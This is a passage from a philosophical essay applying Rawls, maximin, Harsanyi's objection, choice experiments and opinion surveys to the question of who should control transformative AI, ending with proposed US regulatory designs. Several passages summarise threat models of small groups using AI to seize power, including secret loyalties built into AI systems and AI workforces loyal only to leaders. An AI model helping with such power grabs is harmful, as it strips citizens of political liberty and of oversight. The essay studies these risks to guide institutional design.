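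The objection from dependence therefore works against a payment that the five or a temporary majority can stop, but mostly fails against a well-funded constitutional right to that payment. With such a right, people in B would have a secure income but no more say over the AI than before. Whether they would still have a complaint depends on how much having a say matters apart from protecting their income.

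### What people give up to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control by testing whether they will accept less money to make a decision themselves. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz ran a careful experiment of this kind, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), that paired participants as principals and agents. Whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed.

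Each principal could keep the right or delegate it to the agent, and she stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate. At that level of effort, she should be indifferent between the gamble she faced if she kept control and the one she faced if she delegated. Later, the researchers offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached and measured how much guaranteed money each was worth to her.

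If principals cared only about money, the two gambles should have been worth the same. On average, the gamble from delegating was worth about 17 per cent more. Principals turned down better gambles to keep the decision, and a large majority did so to some extent.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler used a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). They asked participants how likely their own answer to a quiz question and a partner's answer were to be right, and separately let them choose which answer to bet on. Given those beliefs, someone who wanted only to maximise her winnings would have bet on herself 56.4 per cent of the time. Participants did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of her expected earnings to stay in control. Because the comparison uses each person's own estimate of her chances, overconfidence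 cannot explain the result.

Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot found the same tendency in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), whether participants stood to gain or lose money. The participants seemed to sacrifice money knowingly.

Taken literally, these results favour B, though they may overstate or understate the value of a say in A. If citizens valued that say at 17 per cent of their income, about $35,000 in B would match $30,000 in A, and B pays $60,000. The top of the range in the quiz experiment gives almost the same figure. But the participants were volunteers who played for modest sums and controlled a decision about their own winnings, whereas a voter in A has one vote among millions in decisions that affect everybody. She might value that much less than deciding for herself, since her vote will almost never settle anything, or much more, because the decisions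 concern her children's schools and her hospital.

Why people want control also matters. In *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2014), Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate three motives: wanting to choose for oneself, wanting to determine what happens to others, and not wanting others to determine what happens to oneself. The third was the strongest. If that holds outside the laboratory, many citizens of B might want protection from the five's decisions more than a say in them. A rival system to switch to, or an independent body that hears complaints, might satisfy them.

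Some people seem to enjoy having power over others. In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman found that a substantial fraction of participants would accept a lower payoff to decide somebody else's, with no other benefit to themselves. This preference may help explain why the five would rather give up money than votes. But enjoying power over others is a poor reason to be given it, so the preference gives them no claim to keep the votes.

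### What the public says about who should decide

Surveys deal with collective authority more directly. In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 49 per cent chose the government and 15 per cent the companies, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. And 81 per cent wanted the government to be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

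Voters can want an office to have authority and still distrust the people who hold that office. When the same survey asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety, only 30 per cent trusted the government more, and 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet 53 per cent of the Democrats in Verasight's survey wanted the government to have the final say.

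Answers also depend heavily on the alternatives a question offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth overall but first among the 15 per cent of respondents who knew least about what AI can do.

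In the same survey, 63 per cent thought that a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop AI with expert-level abilities. Between 59 and 64 per cent said the same about every risk on the list, including mass unemployment and military surveillance, so respondents may have been expressing general unease. That would weaken the result as evidence against B.

By contrast, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) covers a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which most respondents favored company discretion, as its title indicates. The results are compatible, because someone can want a company to be free to refuse its technology for surveillance and still want the government to decide whether a dangerous model can be sold. Each answer supports a check on somebody's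 power, and B has very few checks.

None of these surveys asked people to choose between money and a say. Verasight came closest with a question about Sanders's plan to move half of AI companies' stock into a publicly owned fund. Support was 69 per cent without his name in the question and 64 per cent with it. A respondent could have supported the plan for the dividend, for the voting rights or out of dislike for the companies. A more useful survey would describe A and B to all respondents, state a higher income in B for half of them, and compare the two halves' answers.

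Even that survey would measure preferences, whereas Rawls defined primary goods by what citizens need. If nine people in ten would give up their say over AI for $1,000 a year, the tenth could still need that say to live as an equal of the other nine, who might need it too. Surveys are more relevant to Rawls's worry about the strains of commitment. If most voters want a public authority to have the final say, many of them will find B's terms hard to keep, even if the money is paid on time.

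## Choosing who controls transformative AI from the original position

Survey respondents know roughly whether they would control AI, since most of them will never run an AI company and the five people in arrangement B already do. The parties in Rawls's original position don't know which role they would have, so they have to find an arrangement of control that they could accept both as controllers and as subjects.

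Without the veil of ignorance, many people might accept B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about John Locke's social contract, whose parties know their own sex, wealth and talents. Women, and men with too little property, could rationally give up equal political power for the benefits of living under a government, leaving a small group of propertied men to rule. A cleaner who knows that she will never own an AI could likewise rationally accept the five's offer of another $30,000.

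Suppose the parties can choose among three arrangements for a transformative AI. A single holder could control it, meaning one person or a group that acts together like the five in B. A public body with divided powers could control it, as in A. Or the developer could release the weights to everyone.

The parties in the original position choose principles, and Rawls left institutions to later stages of the thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice*, delegates next write a constitution, then legislators pass laws, and finally judges and officials apply them. At each stage people learn more about their society. The delegates know their country's resources and political culture but still not their own place in it. A decision about who controls a transformative AI fits best at the constitutional stage, where the delegates would have a better idea than the original parties of how likely their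 officials are to abuse power.

The parties start from equal shares, and the people who gain least from any inequality have, in Rawls's words, "so to speak, a veto". Open release looks like a roughly equal division of control over AI, since everyone gets a copy, although a company with a data centre can do far more with its copy than a cleaner with a phone. Still, anyone who wants another arrangement has to explain why the cleaner would be better off under it.

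### What each arrangement could bring

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and represent the prospects of the worst-off person, counting all the primary goods together.

| Arrangement | Holders act well | Holders abuse their power | An outsider misuses the AI | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Divided control | 70 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Open release | 75 | 65 | 2 | 2 |

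A single holder can decide quickly and keep the system away from criminals, but nobody can stop that holder from turning on the public. A divided body loses time to disagreements even when things go well, though one part can block another. Under open release, the holders are whoever has the most computing power. They can do only limited harm because other people run their own copies, but a terrorist has a copy too, and nobody can take it back.

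Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, selects divided control, because 40 is higher than 5 or 2.

Someone who maximises expected value would instead multiply each score by its probability and add the results. Suppose the chance of misuse by an outsider is 5 per cent and the chance that holders abuse their power is *p*. The expected scores are then 89.75 − 85*p* for one holder, 69.5 − 30*p* for divided control and 71.35 − 10*p* for open release.

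| Chance of abuse | One holder | Divided control | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.3 | 66.5 | 70.4 |
| 24.5% | 68.9 | 62.2 | 68.9 |
| 40% | 55.8 | 57.5 | 67.4 |

Control by one holder ranks first while the chance of abuse is below about 24.5 per cent, and open release ranks first above that. Divided control never ranks first here, and would do so only if the chance of abuse were above about 38 per cent and the chance of misuse were above about 20 per cent. A person who prefers it on these grounds therefore has to be very pessimistic about both officials and outsiders.

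This calculation gives all three arrangements the same probabilities, which is unrealistic. When Rawls introduced maximin with a table of gains and losses, he specified that the circumstances do not depend on the person's decision. Here they do, since a holder whom nobody can dismiss has more opportunity to abuse his power, and publishing the weights makes misuse easier. Suppose the chance of abuse is 30 per cent under one holder and 5 per cent under either divided control or open release. Suppose the chance of misuse is 2 per cent under one holder, 3 per cent under divided control and 15 per cent under open release. Divided control then has the highest expected score, 68.2, against 64.4 for one holder and about 63.6 for open release. Defenders of divided control may therefore not need maximin if they can show that dividing power makes abuse much rarer.

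Maximin can also favour concentrated control. Suppose the table's entry for divided control when an outsider misuses the AI were 4 instead of 60, perhaps because the agencies argue over who is in charge while an engineered disease spreads. That would be the worst outcome under divided control, and maximin would select the single holder by one point, even though the worst-off person would still do 35 points better under divided control if the holders abused their power. The parties would have to know whether a divided body could act in an emergency before they could use maximin to support divided control.

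The entry for open release could also change. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues that models with public weights help prevent concentrations of power but require strong defences against misuse. If those defences raised the entry from 2 to above 40, open release would become the maximin choice.

The table leaves out one danger because it doesn't involve anyone seizing or abusing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers who try to keep people in important roles will lose out to competitors who replace people with AI, until the loss of human influence is effectively irreversible. A single holder with no competitors might resist this pressure better than rival agencies, or millions of users with their own copies. Maximin would still select divided control as long as the worst-off person under it scored above 5 when human influence was lost.

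### When it makes sense to look only at the worst outcome

Most sensible people ignore maximin most of the time. Rawls agreed that it is generally a poor guide to choices under uncertainty. In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, he named three features of a situation that make it plausible:

- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that the rule secures.
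- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the original position had all three features to a very high degree. In *Justice as Fairness*, he put less weight on the lack of probabilities, partly to avoid difficult questions in probability theory. He thought probabilities need only be partly unreliable if the secured minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the alternatives could turn out to be altogether intolerable.

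Probability estimates for transformative AI are certainly unreliable. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, November 2026) puts the chance of control by fewer than 25 people at about 23 per cent. That figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and the figure assumes aligned superintelligence this century.

The two largest routes on his list are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent. If that is roughly right, moving the AI into public hands would not remove most of the danger.

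Torges's estimates of 23 and 8 per cent do not give a defender of B evidence for concentration, even though both are below the 24.5 per cent at which open release overtakes one holder. He estimated the chance that a few people gain control, while the row for one holder applies only once someone has it. The parties would need the chance that people who already have such control abuse it, and nobody has good evidence about that.

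Other modellers face similar problems. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes a simulation in which people lose their bargaining position as AI replaces their labour. The simulation uses a range for how soon robots will take over manual work, because credible experts doubt it will happen within three to five years.

Rawls stipulated that well-founded beliefs about probabilities must have some basis in established facts. He noted that history contains more dictatorships, theocracies and aristocracies than democracies, but the parties do not know this, and he doubted that knowing it would help them judge how likely each was for their own society. Delegates at the constitutional stage know more, such as whether their courts are independent and whether their army has ever staged a coup, but they still have no record of how rulers behave with an AI that can replace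 most officials and soldiers. So probabilities are unreliable enough for Rawls's later argument, though probably not for anyone who thinks a rational person can always assign probabilities to uncertain outcomes.

Whether people would care about gains above the minimum depends on what the 40 stands for. Rawls later explained that by the minimum he meant the position of the least advantaged people in a society that fully realises his two principles, with their rights secure and an adequate income. Some readers had thought he meant a natural level of survival, below which a person's well-being plunges. If 40 stands for something like the position Rawls described, a party would have little reason to risk a 5 for the chance of a 90.

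The gains from AI could include more than money, however. Suppose a single holder who acts well would develop a treatment for a child's fatal disease in five years, while a divided body would need fifteen. For that child's parents, the difference between 70 and 90 is their child's life, and it would be absurd to say they care little about it. This is a better argument for concentration than the extra $30,000. But it holds only to the extent that dividing control causes the delay, and a country could give medical researchers quick access to the AI without giving one person control of everything else.

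The minimum must also be secure. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that it is unclear whether they would work at AI speeds. People with vast AI workforces might get around them. If divided control could collapse into one person's tyranny, its worst outcome would be 5 rather than 40. Under maximin, divided control would then no longer rank above control by a single holder, however unlikely the collapse was.

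Rawls's wording in *Justice as Fairness* suggests an answer, because he told the parties to look at the worst positions that the principles would allow when those principles effectively regulate society. A constitution that divides control forbids a takeover, so a takeover would not count as one of those positions. But the five could also write a charter that forbids them to abuse their power, and by the same reasoning we would have to raise their 5. The parties therefore need evidence that a rule would restrain the people it applies to, and they would have very little for a rule that only the five can enforce against themselves.

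The last of the three features, that the alternatives could be intolerable, is the easiest to establish. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup.

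Power is already very unequal, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns even 1 per cent of world output. A LessWrong essay of the same title warns that AI could produce states more totalitarian and more stable than any before, even if the systems reliably do what their operators want.

Rawls set a much lower bar for an intolerable outcome. He thought it enough that a government might limit the political liberties or religious freedom of a small minority for the benefit of a large majority. A single holder who denied one unpopular church the services that every other church relied on could meet that standard even if most people remained rich and free. Open release also has an intolerable outcome, since the 2 could stand for a pandemic caused by a pathogen that somebody designed at home.

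### Why the difference principle needs a separate argument

In the later book, Rawls called the resemblance between the difference principle and maximin misleading, and said his failure to explain this was a serious fault. Readers have often assumed that the difference principle is just maximin applied to income, and he had encouraged them by calling his two principles "the maximin solution to the problem of social justice".

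Maximin and the difference principle can give opposite answers even in the table above. Maximin is a rule for one person choosing without knowing which column will occur, whereas the difference principle ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off person fares. If the parties knew that the holders would act well, they would expect the worst-off person to have 90 under one holder and 70 under divided control, so the difference principle would favour the single holder.

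Rawls separated the arguments by asking the parties to make two comparisons. They first compare his two principles as a whole with the principle of average utility, which requires a society to maximize its members' average well-being. He used maximin here and thought the result quite decisive, because a society that pursued only the average might restrict some people's basic liberties. The parties then take the liberties and fair opportunity as given, and compare the difference principle with average utility plus a guaranteed minimum. Rawls did not use maximin for this second comparison and admitted that the result was less conclusive.

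How strongly maximin counts against B therefore depends on the version of B. In the original arrangement, no legislature can overrule the five, and abuse could deprive citizens of their political liberty or freedom of conscience, so the choice resembles the first comparison. In the reduced version, a legislature can overrule them, so the 5 in the table would be too low. The parties would mostly be choosing between more money and more authority, as in the second comparison, and a defender of A could no longer tell them to reject the $60,000 merely because maximin is cautious.

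Maximin also has a well-known weakness, which Rawls himself described. Suppose one option pays either nothing or *n* dollars, and another pays either 1/*n* dollars or one dollar. Someone following maximin always chooses the second option, even when *n* is a million and they give up the chance of a million dollars to secure a ten-thousandth of a cent. Arrow pointed out a parallel weakness in the difference principle, under which a penny for the poorest can outweigh a billion dollars for the rich.

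Rawls expected competition to keep such cases rare and large inequalities to shrink as more people acquire valuable skills. But training another 100,000 engineers would do little to reduce the five's advantage. In the altered table, the single holder wins by one point. Rawls expected real societies to avoid this kind of result, but the parties could not be sure of avoiding it with transformative AI.

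### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi published a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, before *A Theory of Justice*. In his version, a person chooses between societies assuming she has an equal chance of being anyone in them. Harsanyi argued that she should maximise her expected utility, and so choose the society whose members have the highest average utility.

Harsanyi attacked maximin in a 1975 review of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York, however safe the flight. Harsanyi thought that people who lived by this rule could never cross a street.

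Harsanyi also objected to giving the worst-off absolute priority. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough medicine for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and will die soon anyway. Harsanyi thought the first patient should get the medicine because he would benefit far more, but the difference principle seems to favour the patient with cancer, who is worse off.

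The five's gains alone would not make Harsanyi's method favour B. In a country of 300 million people, a party has a one in 60 million chance of being one of the five, so even if each of them scored a million on the table's scale, the average would rise by less than 0.02. For the method to favour B, concentration would have to benefit nearly everybody else. Harsanyi would also want the table to cover everyone's prospects, not only those of the worst-off.

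Rawls agreed that maximin would be irrational as a general rule. He defended it only for the unique circumstances of the original position, and even there he came to regard it as a useful rule of thumb for helping the parties identify their fundamental interests. He added that maximin is compatible with maximising expected utility if "utility" just means an ordering of options by how well they serve a citizen's fundamental interests. A party who ranks basic rights above everything else can then look very cautious without being cautious by temperament, just as a trustee may refuse to bet a child's inheritance but gamble with his own money.

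This reply moves the disagreement to what should go into the utility function. Rawls said his own version reflected what people need as free and equal citizens, not their actual preferences. Harsanyi used people's preferences but later excluded antisocial ones such as malice and envy. Rawls asked what justified the exclusion, since classical utilitarians counted every pleasure whatever its source. The question matters for AI because some people enjoy having power over others. A theorist must either weigh that enjoyment against the losses of those subject to the power or give a reason for excluding it, and that reason may turn out to be something like a theory of equal citizenship.

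Rawls's most original reply is that the parties are making an agreement, not just placing individual bets. Unlike a gambler, who can try to recover from a loss, they must honour the agreement for life, whatever position they end up in. The strains of commitment therefore rule out any terms they could not reasonably expect to keep. A party who agreed to let a single holder control transformative AI could not complain, when that holder shut down her newspaper, that she had never expected to lose out.

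Harsanyi could answer that these strains are just another harm to include in the calculation. If living under an abusive holder would be unbearable, the parties can give it a score of −500 and recalculate. With the other scores and the 5 per cent chance of misuse unchanged, one holder would then score higher than open release only if the chance of abuse were below about 3 per cent. This may be the better answer for choices that people can later reverse. Rawls would say that it misses the point, because a person cannot make a promise in good faith if she knows she could not keep it, however small the chance that she will have to.

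Control of a transformative AI is unusually hard to reverse, which strengthens Rawls's side. A country that tries high taxes and dislikes them can lower them after the next election. But if it gives one person or group an AI that can replace its police and monitor its opposition, the losers may never get another chance to recover their position.

A single holder could also remove the strains by influencing what people believe and value. In the same interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which a handful of people make the important political decisions, partly by shaping everyone else's information and ideological commitments. People who grew up under such rule might willingly keep its terms. But Rawls thought citizens must form and affirm their aims under free conditions, so loyalty the holder produced this way would not show that the parties could have agreed to his rule.

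Rawls also relied on publicity, the requirement that citizens know the principles their institutions follow and the reasons for them. He argued in section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* that a society that openly follows the two principles supports people's self-respect, because they can see that its institutions are meant to benefit each of them. Officials who had chosen a single holder to raise the average would have to tell a cleaner that they had accepted, say, a 20 per cent chance of her subjection because most people would probably be better off. Under divided control, they could tell her that nobody has to depend on one person's goodwill.

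According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick denied that moral principles have to be public in this way. Harsanyi could accept publicity and still say that the explanation sounds cruel only because it leaves out the diseases the single holder would probably have cured. Officials who chose divided control would also have to mention the people who died waiting for those cures.

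### What people choose behind a veil

Several groups of researchers have tried to put real people behind something like a veil of ignorance. Their experiments cannot settle what Rawls's imaginary parties would agree to, but they test the suspicion that only unusually timid people would give priority to the worst-off.

Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 people. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group of players in a tree-harvesting game, where some players had much better fields than others. The assistant could either increase the group's total harvest, mostly by helping players with good fields, or prioritize those with bad ones. The choices affected what participants earned.

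Participants who did not know their own position consistently chose the principle of helping the worst-off more often than participants who did. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this. They were also more likely to cite fairness unprompted as their reason. When they later learned their position and had a selfish motive to change their minds, they were more likely to keep their first choice.

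The finding about risk supports Rawls's claim that caution is not the only reason to give priority to the worst-off. The finding about people standing by their choices is relevant to the strains of commitment, although keeping to a choice in a game is much easier than keeping to a constitution for life.

But Weidinger and colleagues asked what principle an AI assistant should follow, not who should control it. The researchers built the assistant, chose which principles to offer and could end the game. The five in B could instruct their AI to help the worst-off first, and most of these participants might well approve, but they would have no power to stop the five from changing the instruction next year.

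In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked participants to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected by a decision. In one case, a self-driving car could save several pedestrians by swerving and killing its passenger. Those who did this exercise were more likely to favour saving the greater number. Harsanyi also assumed equal odds, so it is not surprising that participants moved towards his utilitarian conclusion. Anyone who runs such an experiment about control of AI will have to decide whether to tell participants the odds, and that decision may largely determine the result.

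The best-known experiments are by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who collected them in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They asked groups of five students to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew which income class they would be in. The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom, or the average with a guaranteed minimum. The researchers then assigned each student to a class at random and paid them accordingly.

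About three quarters of the groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. This is awkward for the difference principle, because the students preferred the alternative that Rawls compared it with in his second comparison. The result does not count against the first comparison, since no group had to consider giving up its political rights. The stakes were also small, and the students knew the arrangement would last only as long as the experiment.

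To apply the students' principle to the table of AI outcomes, the parties would set a minimum for the worst-off person, reject every arrangement that might fall below it, and choose the one with the highest expected score from the rest. Only divided control qualifies if the minimum is above 5 and no higher than 40. People who agree that nobody should face a life as bad as 5 can therefore reject a single holder without accepting maximin or estimating probabilities.

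A minimum of 4 would exclude only open release. At a 5 per cent chance of misuse, the single holder would then rank above divided control unless the chance of abuse exceeded about 37 per cent. A minimum of 50 would exclude all three arrangements, so the parties would have to design a better one.

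## Comparing institutions that share control

Control of AI can take many forms besides one holder, divided control and open release. Rawls faced a similar choice among economic systems in *Justice as Fairness*, where he compared laissez-faire capitalism, welfare-state capitalism, state socialism with a command economy, property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. He thought only the last two could satisfy his principles. Arrangement B resembles an extreme version of welfare-state capitalism, with generous incomes for everyone and a handful of people in charge, so his case against that system is the most relevant to it.

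### Why Rawls rejected the welfare state

Rawls used part of his last book to correct the many readers who took him for a defender of the welfare state. In *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, O'Neill sets out Rawls's three charges against welfare-state capitalism, one for each part of the two principles. It leaves control of the economy and much of politics "in few hands", so the political liberties lose their fair value. It shows some concern for equal opportunity but lacks the policies to achieve it. And it guarantees a minimum, possibly a generous one, but has no principle of reciprocity to regulate inequalities above it.

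O'Neill imagines a small group that makes every decision about investment and production. Even if taxes and transfers made everyone's income equal, O'Neill points out, the group would still decide what jobs exist and how the rest of society works. So the $60,000 may not answer the complaint about reciprocity, though the five might think it does.

Rawls took the name "property-owning democracy", and much of the idea, from the economist James Meade. In a property-owning democracy, the means of production are privately owned. O'Neill identifies three kinds of policy in it: spreading capital so that each citizen controls a substantial and roughly equal amount, taxing inheritances and gifts, and preventing the use of private money to buy political influence.

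Under liberal socialism, society owns the means of production, but firms still compete in markets, people choose their own occupations and workers may elect their managers. Rawls contrasted this with state socialism, in which a single party plans the economy centrally and violates the basic liberties. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, points out that social ownership doesn't require ownership by the central government, since towns and local communities can also be owners. He adds that the two systems Rawls accepted may be hard to tell apart in practice, because both spread control widely and differ mainly in who holds formal title. For AI, this suggests that who formally owns the company matters less than who can decide what the model does.

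O'Neill also corrects a slip by Rawls, who wrote that liberal socialism disperses economic power among firms and gave the election of managers by workers as an example. Such elections disperse power within a firm. A few giant companies could each be run democratically and still dominate everyone else. If the five handed their company over to its 2,000 engineers, many more people would control the AI, but a cleaner in another city would have no more say than before.

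### Could a stronger welfare state do as well?

O'Neill accepts only one of Rawls's three charges in full. On political liberty, he notes that a welfare state could adopt Rawls's own rules on campaign finance, which Rawls had offered in reply to socialists who called equal liberties merely formal. A legislature could also forbid companies to spend money on politics without changing who owns them. To prove that a welfare state must fail on this count, Rawls needed evidence that these rules do not work while a few people own most of the capital. O'Neill considers that a controversial claim about how politics works, and Rawls did not argue for it.

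Fair opportunity requires good schools and heavy inheritance taxes, but O'Neill denies that it requires everyone to own capital. Samuel Freeman disagrees. He thinks people in every income class must have real opportunities to control productive property. O'Neill replies that Rawls's principle covers only people's chances of coming to control such property. He also mentions a plan by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to give every young adult $80,000, funded by inheritance taxes. The plan would make starting positions more equal, but large concentrations of capital could still build up within each generation.

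Under the difference principle, O'Neill's case for wide control of productive resources relies on counting more than income. A reader who thinks the principle covers only income can therefore accept everything O'Neill says about liberty and opportunity and still conclude that a good welfare state is just.

O'Neill also suspects that Rawls attacked a straw man. The Swedish Social Democrats and Britain's post-war Labour government did more than make cash transfers, and European social democrats widened access to education, which distributes skills before people enter the market. In his later article, O'Neill cites Christian Schemmel's argument that a sufficiently radical welfare state on the Nordic model could meet Rawls's objections.

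The reply works less well for transformative AI than for an ordinary economy. Sweden could regulate its large industrial companies without depending on any one of them to run its courts and hospitals. In B the state depends on the five, so a welfare state would also have to take over at least their power to withdraw essential services, which would begin to redistribute control.

It might also have to act early. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning apply Rawls's property-owning democracy to AI and argue that its owners may be strong enough to avoid taxes by the time governments need to redistribute the gains. They recommend spreading skills, computing power and shares before then. A trucking company could, for example, give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless lorries. Norway fits their argument about timing, since its government asserted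 its rights over North Sea oil at the start and now taxes it at 78 per cent.

Huang and Manning overstate Rawls's preference for property-owning democracy when they report that he ranked it above every form of socialism, because he also accepted liberal socialism. Their proposals spread wealth and access more than they spread authority.

### Which arguments need a change of ownership

Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, examines four arguments for collective ownership and asks of each whether redistribution would be enough.

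One argument starts from the fact that AI companies trained their models on what millions of people had written, drawn and done online. Furendal compares this to the enclosure of common land. He doubts that paying individuals would work, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. People who sell theirs through specialised companies mostly earn $5 to $15 a month. He therefore thinks the public as a whole has a claim to compensation. But a basic income or a capital grant could meet that claim while the companies kept their models, so if this were the only complaint against B, the $30,000 might settle it.

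Another argument is that automation reduces tax revenue, because welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages, and neither machines nor the people they replace pay income tax. Governments could tax capital or land instead. Furendal sees a political advantage in public funds that own shares, because citizens would collect dividends as owners, whereas many people regard taxes as taking what belongs to somebody else. This is a reason to expect less resistance to a fund, but it does not show that justice requires one.

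The demand in Furendal's argument from democratic authority is harder to meet with money. The people who run AI companies make decisions that affect everybody, and nobody outside the companies authorised them. They would lack a mandate even if their interests matched the public's. Laws give voters some indirect influence, so Furendal says only that democratising AI "might very well require" changes in ownership, such as state-run developers or seats on company boards for civil society groups.

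Furendal is firmer about structural power. Poor regions often give tax breaks to companies that promise jobs, even if nobody lobbies for them, because officials fear losing the investment. AI companies could acquire the same influence over whole countries. He argues that redistributing their profits would not remove this influence, and that regulation alone is risky because sufficiently powerful companies could undermine the regulator.

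This is a good argument for moving control, but transferring ownership is only one way to do it. Furendal observes that shareholders own a large company while its managers run it. A regulator that the companies could not intimidate would reduce their structural power without owning anything. Furendal doubts that such a regulator would last, but he also warns that a small political elite can abuse public ownership where the state is not under democratic control, so public ownership has a similar weakness.

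### Five designs for frontier AI

In December 2026 the US Congress was considering three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would leave the developers privately owned and give a public body some power over their models. Four other designs would change who chooses the directors, who owns the developer, who votes its shares or who holds the model weights.

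| Design | Powers that move | To whom | Principle it mainly serves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and blocking | Release; under SAFE AI, also internal use and the pace of development | A regulator under elected politicians | Equal political liberty | Companies or a president capture the regulator; approval delays a safer model |
| Public-interest trustees | Choice of directors | People with no share in the profits | Fair opportunity, if the posts are open to all | Trustees know too little, or hold too few seats to win a vote |
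| Publicly owned developer | All powers over its own models | Officials whom voters can remove | Equal political liberty | Officials use the AI to stay in office; several agencies take too long to agree |
| Citizens' fund with voting shares | Choice of directors, in proportion to its votes | A board that acts for citizens | Difference principle | Founders' shares outvote the fund; the fund puts dividends before safety |
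| Open weights | Instructions, use and choice of users, for the released model | Anyone with enough computers | Fair opportunity, and the difference principle if people can really use their copies | Criminals get the model too, and nobody can recall it |

**Licensing.** *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covers proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models. Schiff had already argued for "truly independent monitors" within the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its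 Hands* (2026). The checkers' independence would depend partly on who chose and paid them, since a checker that a developer can replace has a reason to please that developer.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would move the most power. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before developers could use them internally, the power that outsiders find hardest to challenge. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep.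 Sara Jacobs, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could adopt stronger rules.

Earlier drafts treated the states differently. The original FRONTIER Act of July aimed to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws. If states remain free to regulate, a company would have to capture more than one government to escape control, though it might also face conflicting orders.

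A power to block the five from releasing something cannot make them provide anything. None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would keep a hospital connected or let voters rewrite the AI's standing instructions. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That would help a regulator who could order a shutdown, but in B it would also preserve the five's means of threatening everyone who depends on the AI.

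Capture by the government is as much of a risk as capture by the companies. In July the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but Hess (2026) reported doubts about whether it was really voluntary in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. A statute that listed the grounds for refusing approval could make abuse harder, because a company could then sue if officials blocked its model for another reason, such as its politics.

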